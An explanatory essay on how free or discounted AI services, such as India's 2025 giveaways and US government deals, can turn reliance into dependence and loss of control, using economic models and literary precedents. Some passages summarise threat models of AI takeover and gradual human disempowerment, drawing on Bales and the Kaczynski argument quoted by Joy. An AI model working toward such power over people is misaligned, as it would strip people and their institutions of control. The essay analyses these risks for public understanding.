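# Free goods from AI and the risk of dependence: how societies can take the benefits and keep control

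## What people mean by dependence on AI and loss of control

People, firms or governments depend on an AI system when stopping its use would harm them more than they can bear, whatever they think of it. They lose control when they cannot, in practice, correct the system, replace it or do without it, even if they keep the legal right to overrule it. The two come up together because AI companies supply much of what they make free or below cost, and a cheap, useful service can spread widely before anyone asks what giving it up would involve. Plenty of dependence is harmless. Almost nobody in a rich city could find their own drinking water, for example, and few feel less free because of it. It takes some fairly fine distinctions to tell when dependence on AI is similarly harmless and when it is worse.

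An invented case illustrates most of what people mean by dependence on AI and loss of control. A cooperative of three hundred small farms gets free access to an AI advisory service. A farmer can photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis in seconds, with advice on what to spray. The service also forecasts pests, suggests planting dates and drafts loan applications. On most days its advice is better than that of the cooperative's two paid field advisers, and yields go up. When the advisers retire, the cooperative does not replace them. Farmers switch to seed varieties that earn more but need more precise timing than anyone can manage by eye, and the local bank starts asking for the service's season plan before it lends. Six years in, some members notice that the recommendations favor one brand of pesticide, and they propose leaving. Nobody at the annual meeting can explain how the farms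 would get through the next season without the service, so the motion fails. The service is still free, and nobody has threatened the members.

*Free goods* here are services or income that AI provides to people at no charge, or for well below what they cost to supply. On the first day, the cooperative's app was only a free good, and farmers could ignore it and carry on as before. *Reliance* is regular use of a system by someone who could still manage without it. In the second year, most farmers consulted the service every week, but the advisers still worked nearby and farmers could have phoned them during an outage. *Dependence* is reliance that has become too hard to end. Farmers may have used the app no more often in the sixth year than in the second, but the staff, the seed and the bank's rules had changed around them, so counting how often they opened the app would not have revealed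 their dependence.

Two costs can keep a user from leaving an AI service. The *switching cost* is what it takes to move to another supplier, and the *exit cost* is what it takes to stop using AI for the task altogether. If a farming cooperative uses an AI service to produce plans for its bank, and the bank also accepts plans from a rival service, changing suppliers might take a weekend, while going back to farming without AI would still ruin half the cooperative's members. Competition between suppliers can bring switching costs close to zero without lowering exit costs.

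*Delegation* means letting a system make a choice, or following its advice without judging it. A farmer can depend on a system without delegating any decisions to it. For example, an experienced grower might check every recommendation against the state of the field and reject one in five, but still be unable to farm without the pest forecasts. A neighbor who sprays whatever the system recommends is delegating.

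*Formal control* is the legal right to decide, override or switch off. People can delegate decisions without keeping this right. If a regional authority made subsidies conditional on following the service's spraying schedule, for example, farmers would be handing over a decision they had no right to take back. The members of the cooperative, as described, have full formal control because they own their land, may ignore any recommendation, and can vote every year to leave. They lack *effective control*, which is the practical ability to decide, override or switch off and to bear the consequences. The definition includes the consequences because anyone can delete an app, whether or not they can manage without it.

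### Power to and power over

It sounds odd to call these farmers disempowered, since they grow more food and have more money than before. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes two senses of "power" that help explain how the farmers can be both better off and disempowered. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales focuses on one especially important kind, the capacity to build a flourishing life. *Power-over* is, roughly, the ability to get someone else to do what they would not otherwise have done.

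Power-over and power-to differ in whether one party's gain is another's loss. If one party acquires illegitimate power over another, the other loses something, which Bales calls the dual nature of power. Power-to lacks this dual nature: a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and therefore power-to, and the patients gain power-to as well. Confusing the two senses leads to an argument that is invalid as it stands: AI systems will become powerful, power is always at somebody's expense, so humans will lose it. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power-to, the means of achieving things, but only power-over comes at somebody else's expense.

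Bales still leaves room for concern, because a party can gain power-to by taking resources that others needed, or can use it to change the conditions under which everyone else lives. Bales therefore asks which kind of power humans would lose. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to make decent day-to-day lives. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilization. There is also *domination*, which is subjection to a power that could interfere with you at will. These can occur separately. For instance, an AI system might direct human labor simply by getting rich and paying wages, and Bales points out that such employment need not damage people's daily lives and could improve them.

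Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. The paper sets aside a second route, in which AI spreads into so many activities that people can no longer understand the world well enough to steer it. The cooperative is on that second route, but the distinction between power-to and power-over still applies fairly well. The farmers gained power-to, but they lost power over the supplier because they can no longer make it change course by threatening to leave. They also lost some of their say in how their valley is farmed. The same could happen to a whole society. It could cure more diseases and feed more people while losing control over whoever runs the AI systems, and eventually over its own direction. People would see the gains every day but would notice the loss only when they tried to use the power they no longer had.

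The society may have real power-to, and people may care about that far more than about power-over. But power-to that rests on a service others can change or withdraw is less secure than it looks, and power over the supplier would help make it secure. How much this should trouble anyone depends on how capable AI systems become. Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and he considers it speculative to expect AI systems to gain that much power.

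The cooperative's path has six steps, and a country could follow the same ones. First, a supplier makes an offer worth accepting. Those who would rather decline then come under pressure to accept, because neighbors who accepted are producing more. Users begin to delegate decisions to the system instead of just taking its advice, because checking the advice seems a waste of time. Unused skills and staff disappear, so users can no longer manage without the system. They are then exposed to the supplier, which may change the service, charge for it or end it. Finally, people who live on what AI provides, and who make little that its owners need, lose their bargaining power. When this happens slowly across the economy, culture and the state, it is called gradual disempowerment. None of these steps is inevitable, and a society might stop at delegation, maintain its skills and live very well.

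### An old worry

Samuel Butler had described most of these steps by 1872. His satirical novel *Erewhon* is about a country that has destroyed its modern machinery, and three of its chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. The treatise's author expects machines to evolve far faster than living things, but does not expect them to revolt. They don't need to, because people feed, repair and improve the machines that serve them best, and anyone who neglects to do so falls behind competitors who take more trouble. The author adds that if humanity lost every tool at once, along with all knowledge of how to make more, it would be extinct in six weeks. The Erewhonians compromise on scrapping every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years.

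Butler also presents the opposing view through a second Erewhonian writer, who argues that machines are extra limbs. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, and owning one makes a person more capable and no less free. A century and a half of experience broadly supports the idea that such dependence is ordinary and harmless. People now depend on machines far more than they did in Butler's time, yet they live longer and, in many countries, govern themselves more. It is less clear whether the argument applies to AI, which, unlike a spade, can make some of the decisions about what to do.

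E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) begins where Butler's treatise left off. People live underground in single hexagonal cells, and a system called the Machine meets every need and carries all their communication and knowledge. A woman named Vashti is content with this, but her son Kuno wants the sun and the grass. Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops*, an essay that reads the story as a warning about AI, treats the pair as a choice between passive dependence and self-reliance. It links Vashti's contentment to the "soft despotism" that Alexis de Tocqueville feared, a central power that offers comfort and equality while it wears away independence. According to the essay, two forces push people toward such dependence today: recommender systems, the software that picks what people watch and read, and top-down regulation of AI in the name of safety or justice. Cosmos Institute estimates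 that recommender systems mediate about a fifth of waking life. Defenders of strong AI rules seldom count those rules among the causes of dependence, so the complaint is worth considering.

Forster's story contrasts two temperaments, but it also shows how people lose the ability to maintain what they depend on. Over the years they learn only their own small duties in tending the Machine, until no living person understands the whole. Then faults appear, first in the music, and people complain but get used to them. Eventually the apparatus that carries out repairs needs repair itself. When everything stops, Kuno dies along with Vashti, and the only survivors are outcasts who already live on the surface. Kuno's independence of mind did not help, because one person's wish to manage alone does not supply food, air or the knowledge of how to provide them.

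In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a technical readership with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us." Its best-known passage is a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who had killed three people with mail bombs. Joy had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning who wrote it, and still thought the reasoning deserved an answer. Kaczynski argued that people could lose control without any seizure of power or deliberate surrender. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that keep society running were too complex for humans to make sensibly. The machines would then be "in effective control," and switching them off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also considered the case in which people do keep control,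 and predicted that control would belong to a small elite who no longer needed everyone else's work.

Joy was more worried about self-replicating products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and proposed giving up certain lines of research. These texts are weak evidence, since two are fiction and the third rests on a conjecture. They are useful because they describe mechanisms that people can look for: better results that are hard to give up, competition that puts reluctant adopters at a disadvantage, and a shrinking number of people who know how things work.

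### What experts and the public think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. Panelists rated severity only for risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Panelists did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once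 assuming "pragmatic mitigations," meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Two entries on the list concern dependence. *Loss of human agency* covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems reducing human control, which could leave people feeling disempowered or make them "cognitively enfeebled." *Overreliance and unsafe use* covers misplaced trust in AI systems, including emotional or material dependence on them. Of the panelists, 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency and 111 in overreliance.

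Loss of agency was not among the five risks rated most severe, the lowest of which averaged 3.44 out of 5. Even with pragmatic mitigations in place, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, but put only five above 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth when the whole panel picked the three risks that worried them most.

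Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect the pull of risks outside a panelist's own field, or concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. The scale's limits look important for dependence, because none of its ten areas of harm, which include deaths, infrastructure, money, civil rights and privacy, covers the ability to manage without a system. The farming cooperative, richer than before but unable to leave, would register as almost no harm. Five years is also a short window for dependence, which builds up slowly. The percentages themselves are probably too high. The panelists are risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and earlier research has found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The figures are best taken as a measure of how worried informed people are.

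Panelists disagreed in their written comments. One put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10% as things stand and 5% with mitigations, and held users primarily responsible because they choose what to delegate. Another raised the rating for developers of general-purpose AI, arguing that their design decisions determine how much autonomy is left before anyone uses the system. A third feared a scenario close to Forster's plot, in which people depend so heavily on a system of millions of interacting AI agents, which nobody fully understands, that they could not "just turn it off" to find a fault. The panel as a whole judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the findings, adds that safeguards built into AI models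 may do little about problems such as the replacement of human labor, which may also call for competition policy and labor protections.

In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, around six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Nearly three quarters were also willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. These answers are compatible, and the farmers in the cooperative might give both. But "more control" could mean a right to opt out, which is formal control and fairly easy to legislate, or it could mean being able to opt out and still get a loan.

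## Why AI is offered free or below cost

Every answer from an AI system costs its supplier money, so a company that gives answers away expects a return from somewhere else, such as later subscriptions, advertising, better products or investors attracted by user growth. A government that provides AI free pays for it from taxes and answers to voters for the result, as it does with schools and vaccines. South Korea's public AI service is an example of this public provision, and an income paid to citizens from automated production would be another. Most free AI today is commercial, including some that people receive through their governments.

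### India's free year

In the second half of 2025, three American companies offered Indians their paid AI products for free. Starting in July, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered a year of its Pro plan to all 360 million customers of the phone company Airtel, which valued it at ₹17,000 (about $200). On October 30, Google began offering 18 months of its AI Pro plan, worth ₹35,100, to customers of Reliance Jio, the country's largest phone company. On November 4, OpenAI began offering 12 free months of ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan it had launched in India only that August, according to India Today NE's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Go free for a year to Indian users*. Go normally cost ₹399 a month (between $4 and $5) and had limits on messages, images and file uploads about ten times higher than the free version's.

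The terms made it easier to stay than to leave. To claim Go, people had to register a bank card or an account with UPI, India's instant payment system, and the plan renews at full price unless they cancel. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* advises remaining Go users to cancel close to the renewal date, because OpenAI may end free access as soon as someone cancels. OpenAI also warns that anyone who cancels and comes back loses the promotional price. Jio's customers keep Google's plan only while they pay for a 5G phone plan of ₹349 or more, so moving to a cheaper phone plan can end their AI subscription. This benefits the phone companies, and Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* describes free AI as a way for Airtel to keep subscribers while spending little cash.

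The AI companies mainly wanted people to get into the habit of using their products. In the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, Tarun Pathak of the market research firm Counterpoint Research says the plan was to get Indians "hooked" before asking them to pay. Early figures suggest that free access helps with this but doesn't guarantee it. By December 2025, 73 million people in India were using ChatGPT every day, about seven times as many as a year before, according to Sensor Tower data in Khaleej Times' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025). ChatGPT's free year was then only a few weeks old, so much of that growth probably came before it. Google's free offer for its chatbot, Gemini, was open to 500 million Jio customers, but Gemini's daily users rose only 15% in the first weeks, to 17 million. Nearly half of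 ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened it every day, compared with 14% of Gemini's.

Data is the motive analysts mention most often. Indians switch between languages mid-conversation, and AI companies have few records of how people do that. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* points out that OpenAI and Perplexity had more to gain from such data than Google or Meta, which already held enormous stores of search and social media data. In *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (Abrar, 2026), Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, says the company studies how Indians mix Hindi and English in one session and tries to make its models better at handling it. Some users refuse to let OpenAI train on their chats. But data can't be the whole explanation for giving away a *paid* plan, since people on the ordinary free version produce conversations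 too.

Being the product already on the phone is valuable in itself. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and devices, a figure disclosed in the US government's antitrust case against it. Bundling an AI product with a phone plan gives it a weaker version of the same position. User numbers also impress investors. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the policy publication MediaNama, noted in an article on Scroll that Perplexity's valuation rose after it launched the Airtel offer. Political goodwill is another plausible motive, though there is no direct evidence for it. OpenAI presented its free year as "India-first" and in line with the government's IndiaAI Mission at a time when India had no dedicated AI law, which gave the company reason to seek goodwill.

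### What happened when the free year ended

The earliest Go subscriptions ran out on November 4, 2026, and the others expire month by month after that, so the results are still incomplete. OpenAI has not published how many people stayed and paid. In an interview published by *The Economic Times* the day before the first expiries, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI in India, described turning users into subscribers as the challenge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that Singh gave no number of paying users but said the Indian audience had doubled since January. Worldwide, more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT and more than 1.2 billion use it every week, or roughly one payer for every twelve users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The share is probably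 lower in India, which accounted for about a fifth of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but much less of the revenue, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. Some Indians did pay during the giveaway, and ChatGPT was among the country's three highest-earning apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *India's mobile in-app purchase revenue tops $300m in Q1 2026*.

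Perplexity's free year ended earlier and less smoothly. Airtel's customers had signed up without giving a card number, but about six months in, Perplexity asked them to add one if they wanted to keep the plan. An analyst told Business Today (2026) that this would show the company which users were serious about paying. Airtel said nobody would be charged by default, while Perplexity's email said the plan would renew automatically unless the user cancelled. When the free years began to run out in July 2026, Perplexity reportedly charged people who had not cancelled, and some complained on X (Business Today, *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*). Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, says the Airtel deal helped make India the company's largest market (NDTV Profit, *'We Don't Talk About Finances'*), but he credits much of its jump in revenue in 2026 to a separate tool that charges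 heavy users extra.

OpenAI offers some ChatGPT Go subscribers in India who try to cancel a price of ₹99 a month for three months, a quarter of the normal price. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, the offer may appear after they say in a survey that the price is the problem and that they are moving to Gemini. Subscribers who cancel anyway don't lose much, because OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* now promises free users unlimited everyday text chats too. They mostly give up images, file uploads, data analysis and a longer memory.

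### When a free year pays for itself

Economists have a standard account of introductory offers, which Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer call "bargains-then-ripoffs." Suppose that serving one user costs a supplier 60 a year, in any currency. In the second year, the user could move to an equally good rival that charges exactly what the service costs, also 60. The switching cost, in time, trouble and lost history, is 80. The supplier can therefore charge just under 140 before the user leaves, and earn 80 above its costs. If next year's money is worth 0.9 of this year's, that 80 is worth 72 today. Suppliers who compete for new users will cut the first year's price until the whole deal only just breaks even:

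first-year price = 60 − 0.9 × 80 = −12

A supplier that charges zero loses 60 in the first year and gets back the equivalent of 72 in the second, a profit of 12. It could therefore pay people 12 to sign up and still break even.

The whole result depends on the switching cost, as the same sum shows with other values.

| Switching cost | Highest second-year price | Break-even first-year price |
|---|---|---|
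| 80 | 140 | −12 |
| 67 | 127 | about 0 |
| 40 | 100 | 24 |
| 10 | 70 | 51 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 |

A free year loses the supplier money if the switching cost is below about 67. If users can move their history and settings to a rival in an afternoon, the supplier can't raise its price later, so it has no reason to give anything away now. A rule that made switching easy would probably end both some free offers and some later overcharging, and regulators should expect complaints about the lost offers.

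The second price need not be a swindle. At the break-even price, a user who stays receives 12 now and pays 140 later. In today's money, both this net payment and the cost of two years at 60 each come to 114. Firms competing for new users have returned the later markup to them in advance. If the first year is free instead, the user pays a total of 126 in today's money, which is 12 too much. The real losers are people who did not expect the second price and would have refused the offer if they had.

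The model makes some strong assumptions: that all users stay and would rather pay 140 than do without the service, that the supplier can't commit to a lower price and earns nothing from advertising or data, and that rivals offer new users no discount. If a rival gives new users a free year too, the supplier can charge at most 80 before people leave. Its margin falls to 20, worth 18 today, so it never recovers the 60 it spent.

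Of the model's assumptions, the one that everybody stays is the furthest from what happened in India. On these numbers, a free year breaks even only if five users in six stay and pay. Pathak thought that even 5% of free users becoming subscribers would be a significant number, while an analyst quoted by Outlook Business imagined 10% or 20%. At 5%, each person who stayed would have to bring in a profit of more than 1,300 in the second year. Lock-in alone therefore can't explain the Indian offers unless the average claimant costs far less to serve than the model assumes. That is quite possible, since many people claim a free plan and hardly use it. Advertising also fills part of the gap, because users who never pay can still earn the company money. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reported OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it would show ads in India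 to adults on those two plans.

There has been little overcharging so far. ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399, its price before the giveaway, and OpenAI has cut the price for people who threaten to switch to Gemini. Suppliers behave this way when their users can switch fairly easily.

### Offers that arrive through governments

In May 2026, Malta started a program called "AI for All." Citizens and residents registered with the national digital identity system can have a year of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's $20-a-month plan, once they finish a course on AI. Tech Times (2026) reports that the University of Malta is helping to develop the program, that the course covers responsible use and digital safety, and that Maltese citizens abroad can join too. The program is partly public provision, because the government decided who could have the service and on what condition. The course requirement is sensible,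 since people learn something about the tool before they come to rely on it. But OpenAI still owns and runs the service, and the year will end. If half the country's students and small businesses have organized their work around it by then, the government will have to choose between paying to continue and leaving them to pay for it themselves.

The United States has already had one such renewal. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. GSA (2025) invited other American AI companies to make similar offers. That deal expired on September 30, 2026, as MeriTalk reported, and a new one started the next day. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company waives its license fee, normally $15 per user a month, until December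 31, 2028, and makes the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. About 23 million public employees are eligible, and more than a million federal, state and local workers already had access under earlier agreements.

Under the second deal, agencies pay half the standard price for what they use, whereas the first covered a whole agency for a year for one dollar. An agency whose staff use ChatGPT heavily will almost certainly pay more than before. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, said the first deals let agencies try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase, and that paying by use is "the next logical step" now that they are building it into regular operations. This is close to the two-period model, with a cheap first year followed by a higher price once the habit has formed. The data motive is missing, because OpenAI does not train its models on what customers put into ChatGPT Enterprise.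 The government also negotiated better protection than an Indian student could. It has no minimum order and more than two years of fixed discounts, and GSA says it wants more suppliers to compete. GSA also counts about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI agreements, but that figure is hard to interpret because a discount saves money only on things the buyer would otherwise have bought.

### What users get out of it

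People still benefit from AI that is offered free or below cost. One way to measure what they gain from a free service is to ask how much someone would have to pay them to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in an August 2025 article in *The Wall Street Journal*. American users wanted $98 on average to go without it for a month. Across some 82 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what the companies earned from these products in the US that year. The estimate is rough because it relies on survey answers, and the figure today is probably higher because the products have improved a great deal since then.

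Field studies suggest that the gains are real. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that they solved about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits and warns of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and patients did not report recovering significantly better, but reducing errors at low cost matters most where doctors are scarce. OpenAI's examples from American government are less informative, because the company picked them itself and doesn't report the quality of the work. It reports that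 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now produces most first drafts of literature reviews in under half an hour instead of days or months, and that Georgia's revenue department can digitize a tax form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks.

For many people, a free plan is the only plan they would have. Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he spent three hours a day using the free offers from OpenAI and Google to find citations and improve his writing. He used them because the basic version kept cutting him off. He seems to have understood that companies can get data in return for free access, because he worried about his own and opted out of training.

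The $98 figure, the amount people would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, measures both how much AI benefits them and how much stopping would hurt them. As they reorganize their work around AI, the figure will rise even if the service gets no better. An economist would record the increase as a larger benefit, while somebody worried about dependence would record it as a higher exit cost, and the survey provides no way to separate the two.

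### Is a free offer a trap?

A free offer does not have to be a trap that leads to high prices, and people who accept one are not being naive. Search and email have been free for decades, and billions of people rely on them. In a 2019 paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers found that the median American would have wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year and $8,414 to give up email. The companies never collected any of that money from users, because advertisers were already paying and any company that started charging would have lost users to a free rival. In India, the phone company Jio launched in 2016 with months of free calls and data. Almost a decade later, Indians were paying about nine cents a gigabyte, one of the lowest prices in the world.

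Even when a service is free, its supplier can gain influence over what people find, and both a US court and an Indian regulator have objected to this. In 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine, which left rivals with little chance to grow. India's telecom regulator had acted earlier, in 2016, when it stopped Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people access to a handful of websites without data charges. The regulator's reason was that a company should not make some parts of the internet cheaper than others.

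That influence is larger when a service advises and acts. A search engine shows a page of links, so the user can see other options, but an assistant may show a farmer only the one pesticide it recommends. OpenAI says that its ads in India are clearly labelled and appear below the answer. This is a reasonable safeguard as long as commercial interests stay out of the answer itself, but users have little means of checking that. An assistant may also prove harder to leave than an email service, whose users can switch providers and still write to anyone. An assistant that has learned a person's work and preferences over a year is more useful than a new one, and the supplier largely determines how much of that knowledge the person can take to a rival.

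OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, run all the time and act without a prompt. With permission, a dot can monitor a person's email and calendar, sign in to websites with stored passwords and buy things, although the user must confirm every payment. Dots are on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, at no extra cost until January 13, 2027. A company that wants to stop using them when the free period ends will need to know which jobs they have been doing and which employees can take over those jobs.

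## Why refusing alone is costly, and how groups decide together what to accept

A company that turns down a free AI agent can't stop its competitors from accepting one. If they then work faster or charge less, the company may lose customers even if it was right about the risks. Economists study this kind of pressure with games, small models in which each player's result also depends on what the others do.

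### The adoption game

Suppose two rival firms must each decide whether to adopt an AI system. The numbers stand for their profits.

| | Firm B refrains | Firm B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A refrains** | 5 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **Firm A adopts** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | 4 each |

If B refrains, A earns 8 by adopting and 5 by refraining. If B adopts, A earns 4 by adopting and 1 by refraining. So A does better by adopting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both adopt and earn 4 each, when they would have earned 5 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to refrain wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

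Now suppose that both firms earn 7 when both adopt. Each still does better by adopting and still fears earning only 1 if it alone refuses, but now the race leaves both better off than they were at 5. Managers would feel the same pressure in both games, so neither that pressure nor fast adoption shows whether adopting does harm or good.

Which game is being played depends on where the gains come from. An adopter that mostly wins customers from rivals will lose its gains once the rivals adopt too, but one that wastes less or makes something new can keep them. The customer-support workers who solved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant would presumably still do so if every other company had one, which suggests the game with 7. Financial trading looks more like the game with 4. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that use AI to beat the market, an advantage that shrinks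 as more of them do it. In the model, the firms end up with no net advantage but keep spending, because any firm that stopped upgrading would fall behind. Some adoption makes prices more accurate, but competition pushes firms to adopt more than is useful.

Another test is to ask the firms whether they would accept a rule that bound all of them. In the game with 4, both should want a ban on adoption, and in the game with 7, neither should. But a yes can be misleading, because a large firm may also welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

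The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. Profits might fall from 5 to 4 because the firms passed their savings on to customers, which is what competition is supposed to achieve. Or both firms might earn 7 while the workers they laid off lose more than the firms gained.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a case where layoffs hurt the firms too, because workers are also customers. Suppose that replacing one worker with AI saves a firm 40, but the worker then spends 60 less on the industry's products. If two equal firms share the market, each loses 30 in sales. The firm that automates is 10 better off and its rival is 30 worse off. When both automate, each gains 10 from its own decision and loses 30 from the other's, so each ends up 20 worse off. More competition makes this worse, since a firm with many rivals bears only a small share of the sales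 lost when it automates. With one set of illustrative numbers, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

The result depends on what happens to the laid-off workers. If they find new jobs at the same pay, no spending is lost and there is no trap. If they move to better-paid jobs, automation adds to demand and firms automate too little, because most of the extra spending goes to their rivals. The wages of laid-off workers a few years later are some of the best evidence about which case applies. In the past, many displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see little sign so far that AI will be different. Their basic model holds output fixed, so it leaves out much of what people hope to get from AI. In an extension of the model, more productive AI makes the excess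 automation worse, because each firm automates to take market share from rivals who are doing the same.

### How strong the pressure is in practice

In September 2023, fewer than 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, according to the bureau's figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Part of the rise came from the bureau widening its question in between. Use also varies widely by industry, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI.

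This is quick for a new technology, but three quarters of firms still don't use AI four years after the launch of ChatGPT. If refusal had cut most firms' profits from 5 to 1, far more of them would have adopted AI or closed. Not many adopters seem to be earning profits of 8, either. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before. The claim that nobody can afford to refuse is therefore too strong for the economy as a whole, though it may well be true of software. However, the Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a bank, and a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional email the same as one that couldn't operate without it.

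Sometimes the pressure works against adoption. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models health care, where some AI tools fit into existing work and others help only if a whole system reorganizes around them. A hospital that reorganizes alone bears the cost and gets little of the benefit, so each hospital waits for the others. In the model, adoption stalls most where the technology would be most valuable. Nobody has yet fitted the model to data, but it suggests that groups sometimes need to act together to *accept* a technology.

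In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) gives a more general reason to expect delay. He accepts that AI will be very powerful and that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around it. But he thinks this will take much longer than the year or two some people at AI companies expect, because people are involved at every stage and people are slow. The United States took about 40 years to distribute electricity properly, though Cowen doesn't expect AI to take that long.

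Individuals can feel the pressure well before their institutions do. Cowen says that an 18-year-old today has to work hard at AI or risk being years behind by 23, and that this applies to dog trainers as well as programmers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could develop a technology safely, or unsafely for faster progress and higher immediate rewards, with a risk that built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose the unsafe route. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind also mattered. A laboratory race is very different from a real one, but boards of directors can probably feel the same fear.

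Slow institutions give societies some time to decide what they want from AI, but they would also be slow to go back. A tax office that needs ten years to reorganize around AI might need another ten to reorganize without it. Cowen doubts that a market can keep out the more productive technology in the long run. Protectionist rules may delay AI, but people can do AI work from other countries.

### What it is worth to be able to go back

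Suppose that adopting an AI system brings a gain of 10 now. Later it turns out well, with a further gain of 50, or badly, with a loss of 100. The chance that it turns out well is 0.7. A group could adopt for good, wait until it knows how things turn out, or adopt now with the possibility of leaving later at a cost of 20. On average, these choices are worth:

- adopting for good: 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 15
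- waiting to learn: 0.7 × 50 = 35
- adopting with a way out: 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 39

A group that considered only "yes" and "never" would say yes, because 15 is better than nothing. Waiting is worth more than twice as much, since it gives up the 10 but avoids any chance of losing 100. Adopting is better still if the group can later stop without losing much. In a 1974 paper on building on wild land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument that keeping a choice open is valuable in itself when people can't undo a decision and expect to learn more later.

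The value of a way out depends on the exit cost. Adopting with a way out is worth 45 minus 0.3 times the exit cost, so it beats waiting as long as that cost is below about 33. If the exit cost is 100, the way out is worth nothing and adopting is worth only 15, the same as with no way out. A group can therefore sensibly adopt when the exit cost is 20 and still get stuck if it rises before the bad news arrives, as tends to happen when unused skills and staff disappear. The farming cooperative, whose members couldn't leave their free advisory service, had two field advisers at the start. On these numbers, it should have been willing to pay up to 24 to keep its exit cost at 20 instead of letting it reach 100. Keeping one adviser on the payroll might have been enough, although in most years it would have looked like a waste of money.

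The value of 35 for waiting rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that a group can learn how adoption turns out without adopting, but if everyone waits, nobody learns anything. The second is that waiting costs only the 10. If rivals adopt in the meantime and take business worth more than 20, waiting becomes worse than even irreversible adoption. Competition can therefore push a careful firm into a decision it would otherwise have been right to postpone. Firms that wait together don't lose business to one another, and a few of them can try the technology on behalf of the rest.

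### How the Amish decide

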